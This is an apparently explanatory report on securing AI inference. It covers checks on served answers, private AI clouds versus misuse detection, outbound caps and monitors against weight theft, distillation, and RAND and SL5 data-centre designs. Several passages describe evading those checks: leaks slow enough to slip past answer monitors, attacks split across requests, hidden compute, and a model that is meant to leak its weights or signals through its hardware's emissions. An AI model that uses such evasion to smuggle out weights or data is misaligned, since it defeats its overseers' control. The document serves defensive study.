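Neither a hash check nor attestation at start-up can detect a bit that flips later. The server can repeat the hash check on the weights in GPU memory, but a flip could still affect every answer until the next check. The operator has to check the model's calculations or its answers to find changed code, faulty chips and serving bugs.

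| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed weights | A swapped or altered file | Later changes, altered code, bugs |
| Attestation | Unapproved software at start-up | Later changes, bugs in approved software |
| Recomputing a sample | Most faults that affect a sampled answer | Rare or targeted changes |
| Comparing output statistics | A general change in behaviour | Rare or targeted changes |
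| A TEE checking the GPU's results | Wrong arithmetic on the GPU | Attacks on the TEE itself |
| Cryptographic proof | Any departure from the agreed calculation | Mistakes in the agreed calculation |

### Why two correct runs can disagree

An answer recomputed on a trusted machine can differ from the original even when both machines are working correctly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, FP16 can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

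Serving software may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests are in the batch, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may differ too.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They had turned off random choice of tokens but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

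He and colleagues then rewrote the main calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. Later that month, SGLang's developers reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

Deterministic inference makes checking much simpler, because any difference between the served answer and the recomputed one is evidence of a fault or an attack. The checker still needs the same software version and the same type of chip, since different chips may add numbers in different orders. If the service picks tokens at random, the checker also needs the random seed, the number that determines those picks. Comparing answers won't reveal a bug in the shared software, because both machines will make the same mistake.

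### Recomputing a sample

The operator can recheck a random sample of answers. The checking machine already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one by one. Rechecking 1% of answers should therefore take less than 1% of the service's capacity.

The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many answers they alter. If the operator rechecks a fraction *q* of answers and the attacker changes *n* of them, then

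chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If the operator rechecks 1% of answers, an attacker who alters 300 answers has a 95% chance of being caught, but one who alters a single answer has a 1% chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting serving bugs but badly for detecting an attack like Eclypsium's if the attacker targets one official's question about Taiwan. For sensitive uses, the operator could recheck every answer, which would take more computation.

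Without deterministic inference, the checker has to allow for rounding differences. It can accept a token that was almost as likely as the top choice and flag one that was very unlikely under the reference model. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, describes a check that uses the same random seed on both machines, which leaves few tokens that an honest server could have picked. With 300 tokens of output, the check could distinguish a model with weights rounded to four bits from the correct one almost perfectly. It requires no extra work from the server. An attacker could still tamper in small ways that look like rounding.

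Outsiders who have a trusted copy of a model can check a service without access to its server. They send the same prompts many times to the service and to the copy, then test statistically whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this method and detected a typical alteration 77% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be deliberate cost-cutting, a bug or an attack.

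### Checking every calculation

A TEE on the CPU can check a GPU's work for much less than it would cost to repeat it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the GPU claims that A × B = C. Freivalds' algorithm picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, and this test takes about 50 million. A wrong C has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one test, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests, each with a new random column. These figures assume exact arithmetic, and rounding again requires some tolerance.

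*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called VeriAttn, which uses Intel's TDX and any ordinary GPU. Earlier systems ran the multiplications on the GPU and the remaining steps in the TEE, which is slow for language models because a long prompt produces very large intermediate tables. VeriAttn moves more of the work to the GPU and checks it in the TEE. On models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it produced the first token of the reply to a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the earlier approach, and later tokens in 10,000-token answers 3.9 to 5.4 times faster.

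These comparisons are with other protected systems, so a developer would still need to measure the loss against ordinary serving. VeriAttn protects only the correctness of the result, so the GPU's operator can still read the weights and prompts. The check also relies on the TEE being secure. An attacker who can forge TDX reports, as in TEE.fail, could falsely claim that the checks had taken place.

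A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust any hardware. The server publishes a short commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced it. These proofs are practically impossible to fake, but they are slow to produce because the server has to express the whole model as a set of equations. In 2024, one such system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues found zkLLM about a hundred times slower than VeriAttn. It is too slow for a chat service, but an auditor might accept the wait to confirm that a few important test results came from the model the developer named.

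## User privacy and the detection of misuse

Attestation can protect users as well as developers. Several companies now offer AI services in which a user's phone sends a prompt only after checking that the server runs software meant to keep out the company's own staff. Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute followed in 2025. The company running one of these services shouldn't be able to read a contract that a lawyer uploads or the requests of someone planning a crime, so misuse is harder to find.

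### How a private AI cloud handles a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone sends a request to a larger model. A load balancer gives the phone a short list of servers that are likely to be free. The phone checks each server's attestation report against a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it. The load balancer and the rest of the data centre handle only ciphertext.

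Like the log Meta uses, Apple's makes it hard to give one user a special version of the software. For this to work, nobody should be able to edit the log unnoticed. The usual solution is a Merkle tree, in which the log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

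To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the phone computes the root itself. Even with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. Anyone who saved an old root can also demand proof that the current log still contains every earlier entry, which the operator can't provide after deleting one. The operator must show everyone the same root, because otherwise it could keep a separate log for its victim.

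Encrypting a request doesn't hide who sent it. An attacker who had broken into one server would want to steer a particular person's requests to it. To prevent this, all three companies send requests through a relay that another company runs. Apple and Meta use a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. The company's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption but sees only the relay's address, and the prompt inside stays encrypted until it reaches the protected server. If the companies running the relay and the gateway shared their information, they could match users to requests.

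The company also has to turn away strangers without learning who its users are. Apple does this with blind signatures. In simplified form, the phone picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends Apple m·r^e, where *e* is part of Apple's public key. Apple signs this by raising it to a secret power *d*:

(m·r^e)^d = m^d·r

where all the arithmetic is modulo a large number. The phone divides by *r* and is left with m^d, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the phone later uses the token, Apple can verify the signature but can't tell which phone it signed it for.

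Small mistakes can undo this anonymity. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two ways that changing encryption keys could have identified users. If a company gives one person a unique key, it can recognise that person's requests by it. Meta now distributes its keys through Fastly, which also runs its relay. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) adds that for some features, the phone connects directly to its server once it has one, so Meta may see the phone's internet address. In those cases, Meta relies on selecting servers at random and strictly limiting retries.

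The server must also not retain the request. Apple's servers delete a user's data after replying, and at every restart they replace the keys that encrypt their storage, which makes anything left there unreadable. They have no remote login, and only approved types of log entry can leave them. Meta turns off persistent KV caching, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with each new message, and the server has to reprocess it.

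Web searches are an exception. When Meta's model needs current information, it sends up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. The queries aren't linked to the user's identity, but 100 characters can hold a client's name and the subject of a dispute. Users can turn searches off and see which queries the model sent.

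### What outsiders can verify

The three services differ most in how much a user has to take on trust.

| | Apple | Google, at launch | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the server's report | The user's device | Google's own systems, which vouch for the server | The user's device |
| Programs open to inspection | All, to anyone | Hashes only, except for hired auditors | All, to eligible researchers |
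| Public log | Outsiders can detect deletions | A ledger of hashes | A signed list kept by Cloudflare |
| Independent review | Research tools and rewards for finding flaws | One published review | Two published audits |

Apple lets outsiders verify the most. It also publishes some source code and a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac. In *PCC* (2024), Trail of Bits judged the design far better than many others, but noted that the promise to keep no data could hold only if Apple used the system for inference and not for training. Apple has up to 90 days to publish a program after logging it, so a harmful version could run for three months before outsiders could examine it, although Apple couldn't later deny that it existed.

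Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors further checks on delivery. In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every machine in the fleet, which Apple can add to but not rewrite, as a safeguard against tampered hardware. For components that could leak user data, attestation also depends on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key, like the one in TEE.fail, shouldn't be enough alone to impersonate a server. Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so early users may have had fewer of them.

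Google's first release requires much more trust. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the main models run on TPUs, on a platform that has no administrator logins and that Google considers comparable to a TEE. The phone encrypts its request to a key held in Google's key store. The key store uses that key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, which manages work across Google's network and checks the attestation reports.

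Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed this design for the security firm NCC Group. The review took 100 person-days and excluded the AMD platform that protects the CPUs. They found strong protection against a rogue administrator, but concluded that Google as an organisation could still expose user data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. They consider this power unavoidable because whoever builds the chips could add a hidden leak. Such a leak is possible, but approving a modified server is far easier than altering a chip, and the modified server would be harder to hide if phones checked its software against a public log. Google planned to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence in later releases.

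They also found that timing at the relay might reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google replied that this is difficult because many people use the system at once.

Meta's design has had closer public scrutiny. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the design's two audits. One flaw was that WhatsApp accepted whatever firmware version a server reported, so a server with old, vulnerable firmware could claim to be up to date. WhatsApp now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD, according to Trail of Bits. Another flaw was that reports lacked the client's nonce, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta has fixed this flaw, but researchers still listed the system as vulnerable to diverted connections in September 2026.

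WhatsApp users can also export a report of what their phone sent and which servers processed it. But researchers can't check what instructions the model follows or how its classifiers label a message, because the models and system prompts stay private. They can only check whether the software lets messages out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated their privacy measures on business customers. OpenAI offers eligible ones zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. The text is still readable on OpenAI's servers while the model processes it.

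In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which adds a search for patterns across a customer's requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the records stay on the customer's own infrastructure, where automated systems scan them and send OpenAI a signal that identifies the type of activity. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the records itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

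OpenAI's Private Inference is closer to Apple's design because it processes requests in isolated hardware. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test on 25 November. Only a few companies have access, and OpenAI hasn't set a date for a wider launch. Private Safety Processing has been rolling out since September.

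Anthropic began with a stricter policy, announcing in June 2026 that it would keep all customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help detect new kinds of cyberattack. After customers objected, it released an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November, which still requires the 30-day record but lets customers keep it in their own cloud storage under their own keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the record for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds signs of a sophisticated attack, the customer gets an alert with details. Anthropic also gets an alert, but not the text.

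This changes where the record is stored, but the same parties can still read a prompt while the model processes it. Anthropic's 2025 design for confidential inference would address this, but Anthropic presented it as a research sketch rather than a planned feature.

Smaller companies already sell stronger privacy. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that decrypts prompts only inside a TEE with an NVIDIA GPU, so Cohere's staff can't read them. It lists the remaining risks, such as traffic patterns and physical attacks, but doesn't mention monitoring for misuse.

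Consumers have fewer options. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. According to The Geek's *OpenAI добавила защиту личных переписок в ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's Locked Chats feature puts conversations behind a PIN but doesn't add end-to-end encryption or change how long OpenAI keeps them. The PIN would protect the lawyer's conversations from a colleague who borrows the laptop, but it wouldn't protect them from OpenAI.

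### A harmful project in harmless pieces

Providers find misuse by filtering requests and by reviewing stored conversations when an account looks suspicious. The second method matters because a careful user can avoid sending any request that looks harmful.

Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's network and spreads the work over 40 requests in two weeks. In one request, they ask how to tell which software a server runs. In others, they ask for help with a script that tests logins and for a polite email from an IT department. Students, administrators and security testers ask for such things every day. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this kind of risk as the reason for the company's new system, because its existing checks judge each interaction alone.

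A simple calculation shows how much the detector gains from seeing the requests together. Suppose there is one attacker for every 100,000 ordinary users, and each of the 40 requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the requests were independent pieces of evidence, then after *n* of them

odds of an attacker = (1 / 100,000) × 1.5^n

| What the detector sees | Requests | Odds that the user is an attacker |
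| --- | --- | --- |
| One request | 1 | 1 to 67,000 |
| One of four accounts the attacker uses | 10 | 1 to 1,700 |
| The whole project | 40 | 110 to 1 |

The last figure overstates the likelihood of misuse, because real requests aren't independent and a tester working for the hospital might send all 40. Still, the whole project would clearly justify a closer look, whereas no provider could act on odds of 1 to 67,000.

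A private AI cloud leaves the detector close to the first row. The server keeps nothing after it replies, and the relay and blind signatures prevent the company from linking one request to the next. These features stop an insider from targeting the lawyer, but they also stop the company from noticing the attacker, who can start a new conversation for each request. A classifier can check earlier messages only within the same conversation, because the phone sends them again.

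### Classifiers inside the protected area

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that privacy and the prevention of misuse can coexist. She wrote the essay on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In her proposal, every request must pass through safety classifiers inside the TEE, and attestation proves that the software includes them. Flagged requests go to a second private system, which decides what to do without showing anyone the text.

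Google already runs its safety filters in TEEs, where they check the model's answers against the company's policies. Meta goes further in hiding its classifiers' results. It disguises even the amount of traffic they receive, so that staff can't use it to infer the results.

This method reveals almost nothing to the company and can block an openly harmful request. It would miss the hospital attacker, because the classifier has no memory of earlier conversations. An attacker whose request is blocked can also reword it hundreds of times, since the company has no account to close. Engineers can't read the cases the classifier got wrong, so they have to improve it with test data and users' complaints.

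The TEE could instead keep an encrypted risk score for each user, which would let the classifier combine evidence from many conversations. The service would then have to recognise returning users, which would reduce the anonymity that the relay provides, though the company still wouldn't see the text of their conversations.

Gloria Z points out a further gap for regulators, which is that the operator could start a second VM without any classifiers and the first VM's attestation report would look the same. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, hiding 1% of them would provide 10^17 operations per second. They would reach 10^24 operations, a strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days. A developer can narrow the gap for its own model by releasing the weights' decryption key only to a VM that contains the classifiers, but the operator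 could still run a different model.

### Narrow signals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems would have a better chance of catching the hospital attacker because they compare requests over time. @IT's *AnthropicがフロンティアAIセキュリティサービス「EFS」を発表* (2026) describes analyzing activity across several sessions as a main purpose of Anthropic's system. If all 40 requests came from one company's account within 30 days, the scanner could analyze them together. It would miss a project that took longer, and would probably miss one split among several companies' accounts or AI providers.

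The signal reveals which customer triggered an alert and for what type of activity. A label with eight possible values carries only three bits, far less than a transcript. But the scanner that chooses the label has to read everything, and a later version could look for something else, such as criticism of a government. Publishing the list of labels and recording each version of the scanner in a transparency log would make such a change visible. Customers would also need attestation to confirm that the logged version is the one reading their data.

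These systems also require a record that a stateless service wouldn't keep. A thief who breaks into the customer's storage and obtains its keys could read up to 30 days of prompts.

Sending alerts to the customer and keeping the records in the customer's storage helps if the attacker is an employee using a bank's account, since the bank's security team will want to know and can look at the full record. If the customer is the attacker, the alert warns them, and they control the storage that holds the evidence.

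False alarms are harder to resolve without the text. If ten authorised testers send requests like these for every real attacker, ten out of eleven alerts will be wrong, and the provider can't tell which. OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle such mistakes, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your*.

### Review with the user's consent

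OpenAI's approach lets customers investigate an alert themselves and share relevant records if they want to appeal or support an investigation. OpenAI sees only what the customer chooses to share. This works well for an honest security tester, who can show their contract with the hospital.

An attacker can refuse to share anything, or share only the harmless parts. The provider then has to decide from the signal alone. It could suspend anyone who refuses, which would make the system more effective but the consent less voluntary. In a private AI cloud with anonymous users, the provider has nobody to ask. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges such designs still face.

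### Limits on which models are private

A provider can also limit strong privacy to models that couldn't do much harm. Anthropic's June policy worked roughly this way, since the retention rule covered its most capable models. The provider gives up monitoring of the weaker models, but their misuse would do less harm. It can still see all the traffic to the most capable models, so customers with confidential work have to accept that or use a weaker model.

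Competition makes this policy hard to maintain. Anthropic acknowledged that it could damage its business, especially if rivals didn't adopt the same policy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches in August, and Anthropic moved the records to customers' storage three months later. The policy also depends on knowing which models are dangerous, and a model that can't plan an attack may still write a convincing email for one.

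### Who has a claim to the data

Privacy advocates are right that stored conversations can end up being used for other purposes. A court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, although the users weren't suspected of anything. A provider that promises not to read chats can still be compelled to produce them, unless its system never stores them. The advocates' concern about expanding surveillance is also reasonable, and some safety researchers share it. Gloria Z, for example, considers mass surveillance in the name of AI safety one of the worst possible outcomes.

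Safety researchers have a strong case for keeping some ability to examine requests together, because filters that judge one conversation at a time can't reliably catch a harmful project split across several. They also need to discover kinds of misuse that nobody has yet trained a classifier to recognise. People have often done this by reading transcripts, and a system that returns only fixed labels is a poor substitute.

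Law enforcement, by contrast, needs evidence about a particular suspect after a crime. A stateless service has no records to hand over, even under a valid warrant. Police can ask a customer that keeps its own records, such as a bank, but this is little help when the customer is the suspect. US law already requires one exception to zero retention. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention. A service that hides images from its operator would need a way to release flagged ones, and that mechanism would need the same public scrutiny as the rest of the software.

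The best arrangement probably depends on the model and the customer. For message summaries on a phone, a stateless service with built-in classifiers seems reasonable, because the possible harm is small and the messages are very private. For businesses using the most capable models, records under the customer's control and narrow signals keep much of the privacy and still give the provider a fair chance of detecting a harmful project split into parts. None of the proposals works well for anonymous individuals using those models, so a provider that offers them full privacy must accept missing some attackers.

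## Outbound limits and data centres built for high-security inference

Most of the protections described so far are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. An outbound limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so it can still help after an attacker has got in. It works because a leading model's weights are far larger than most of what those systems need to send.

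### How size helps the defender

An employee can remember an algorithm and describe it to a rival, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, as Grunewald and Brass Gershovich point out in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from an AI policy think tank. A thief has to move the file, and the time this takes depends on the connection:

time = size of the weights in bits / bits sent per second

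Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Outbound rate | Time to send 2 TB |
| --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

A thief could copy out a model's weights overnight at 1 Gbit/s, but would need half a year at 1 Mbit/s. The operator would have that long to notice, and the developer might have released a better model by then.

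The cap on outbound data has to cover the total leaving all the machines that hold a copy of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights. If the weights total two terabytes, each server would send 200 megabytes, which would take 27 minutes at 1 Mbit/s.

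A thief can also shrink the file. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits loses some quality but cuts the size to a quarter, so a transfer that would have taken 185 days takes 46. The operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest version worth stealing.

Outbound limits don't protect small secrets. The lawyer's 4,000-token contract takes up about 16 kilobytes and would leave in about an eighth of a second at 1 Mbit/s. A 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes. If thieves have already copied the encrypted weights from a storage system with no outbound limit, they only need to get the key past the serving system's limit. The operator therefore needs to limit outbound traffic from the storage systems too, and keep the key where the serving software can't read it.

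### The bandwidth that users need

The operator can't set the cap below what the service sends its users. Suppose 10,000 people are using it at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token:

10,000 × 50 × 4 bytes = 2 million bytes per second = 16 Mbit/s

That is enough to carry the weights out in about 12 days. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 Gbit/s, which could carry the weights out in under three hours. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would support only 625 users. Strict caps therefore suit an internal research cluster or a small government service much better than a public chatbot.

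If compression reduced the text to a third of its size, the operator could lower the cap to match, and the theft would take 35 days instead of 12. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests two other ways to send less data for each answer. The operator could remove the model's written reasoning before the answer leaves, or combine results inside the protected area and send only what users need.

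Anthropic introduced outbound limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls and called them preliminary. At that stage they worked partly by flagging unusual traffic, which security systems could then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would struggle to finish the theft before someone noticed. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

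The limits are still in use. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists them among ten controls that Anthropic named that month. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limits are. The ten controls are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws.

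An attacker who takes over a router can change an outbound limit set in its software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for hardware that can't send data faster than a fixed rate, so that the limit holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who used the whole connection to send out weights would leave no room for answers, and users would quickly complain. A more careful thief who controlled an inference server could hide data in answers that look normal, because a model can usually word a reply in many ways.

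Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this by recomputing answers on a trusted server with the same random seed, like the DiFR check for tampering. Hiding data changes some of the tokens, so the answers will differ, but the check has to allow for rounding differences, which leaves a little room for hidden data. For one 30-billion-parameter model, they estimated that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden data undetected. At a busy service, that would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The same factor of 200 would turn the 12 days in the earlier example into more than six years.

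A patient thief could change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, and take a cautious upper estimate, *q*. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

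1 + λ(A − q)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ, the weight it gives to each answer, from earlier answers only.

Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5, the highest value the researchers would allow. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If 10% of answers are suspicious, the average factor is exactly 1:

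0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

An honest server's score therefore doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers raise the alarm at 200. Including the risk that they underestimated *q*, they put the total chance of a false alarm at no more than 1%. If an attack made half of all answers suspicious, the score would typically pass 200 after about 11 answers.

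In tests on four open models, the monitor typically raised the alarm within 6 to 14 answers when the attacker didn't know the random seed. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could better imitate honest mismatches, and the monitor missed some slow leaks over the course of 250 answers. Those leaks were too slow to be much use for stealing a large model's weights, but they could still carry a key or a password.

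Rinberg and colleagues note that the check also offers no defence if the model is intended to reveal its weights. The trusted server would then produce the same answer, so the check would detect no mismatch.

### Learning from ordinary answers

A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Outbound limits don't prevent it because the service has to let answers through. Checks that recompute answers to detect hidden data don't prevent it either, because the rival uses the genuine answers, which match the recomputed ones.

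Distillation also requires far less data than stealing the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model does better on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology. At 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would total 400 megabytes, one five-thousandth the size of the weights. The service with 10,000 users sends that much every 200 seconds.

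A distilled model copies the original imperfectly and may do well only on the kinds of task in the transcripts. But Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a rival could acquire dangerous abilities without the training that makes the original refuse harmful requests. Distillation was among the kinds of misuse that Anthropic (2026) disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and one case involved its most capable class of models.

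A developer can make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. On its Fable 5 model, a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text the main model writes between tool calls. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts, those models improved less on coding and cyberattack tests, though biology results were mixed. The company described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

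The other approach is to look for customers who send unusually many similar requests, which requires some of the monitoring that private AI services give up. As distillation becomes harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, so a developer who blocks distillation may also need to strengthen the protection of its weights.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND proposed a data centre designed around these problems from the start, to protect trained models from the most capable states. The design divides it into strictly separated zones, so breaking into one doesn't automatically give access to the others.

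Data moves between zones over one-way links called data diodes. In a typical optical diode, the sending end has only a light source and the receiving end has only a detector, so even compromised software can't send anything back. An operator could use one diode to bring prompts in and another to send answers out. The inbound link then can't carry weights out, so the operator can concentrate its limits and checks on the outbound link.

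One-way links complicate ordinary communication. A computer normally waits for confirmation that a message has arrived and sends it again if none comes. A one-way link can't carry that confirmation back, so the computer has to send extra copies or error-correcting data in advance. Staff also can't log in remotely over the link to fix a fault.

RAND's design includes only the functions that the facility needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits. A system that accepts only text, for example, has no video decoder for an attacker to exploit. Keeping the system small also makes formal verification more practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. RAND wants the protocols that pass data between zones to be formally verified. Such a proof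 can't show that the specification was complete, or that a wire doesn't give off a readable signal.

In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) show how designers might arrive at such a facility using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from the losses to prevent instead of a list of threats. They mapped the steps in running a generic data centre and removed the unnecessary ones. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and as few people on site as possible. The service would be available only intermittently, to users who can tolerate delay. Comer and Young think there is a limit to how much added controls can improve the security of a general-purpose data centre.

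RAND acknowledges that its facility is unsuitable for general use because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The design would not suit the lawyer's chat assistant or a programming agent that needs constant internet access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, though emergency responders would presumably need a more available service than the one in the slides. Fixed software also has a safety drawback, because an operator who discovers a new way around the model's filters may not be able to update them quickly.

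### The SL5 standard and NIST's draft

Developers who want to build a high-security site have had little specific guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train leading models, and found that the standards were written for other kinds of computer system. Many standards, for example, assume that operators can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators over links with no inspection points.

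Two documents from 2026 begin to fill the gap. In March, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI developers, data centre companies and government specialists, published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard. The acknowledged contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who may not endorse everything in the standard. In July, NIST published a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers a wider range of AI data centres in less detail.

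| | SL5 standard, version 0.1 | NIST's draft SP 800-239 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Accelerators that protect their own memory and keys, encrypt their links and resist tampering | Hardware-based start-up checks and confidential computing |
| Premises | Shielded rooms with double-door entry and alarms | Left to a separate effort |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and two people present in secure rooms | Vetting left to a separate effort, but people approve critical actions |
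| Suppliers | Inspections, security terms for subcontractors, and more than one source where feasible | Describes the threats, but leaves full coverage to a separate effort |

The SL5 standard is written to defend against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly useful to a developer close to automating AI research, whose models might be worth more for internal use than as products. The protected network has no connection to outside networks, so the standard doesn't describe how to run a public service.

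Within that network, the weights stay in smaller areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only tested and signed programs can run there, and hardware caps outbound data. Staff who need to move more than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted disks. Other work, such as experiments that AI models design and run, takes place outside the enclaves in confined environments.

**Hardware.** The standard requires more than current AI chips provide. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation depends partly on the CPU's trusted execution environment, which attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to keep the host out on its own. They also warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to get data out, which signing programs doesn't prevent.

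The secure rooms follow US government rules for handling classified intelligence. They normally have no windows, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones aren't allowed. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. The walls and power supply block stray signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Cabinets for machines that use the weights must also weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

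**Staff.** A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so a network cap achieves little if someone can carry the weights out of the building. Only people with the highest of the five clearances may enter secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval must involve someone with that highest clearance. The company repeats its background checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the clearance. It can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to detect an agent working for a state, and they leave open whether governments need to help.

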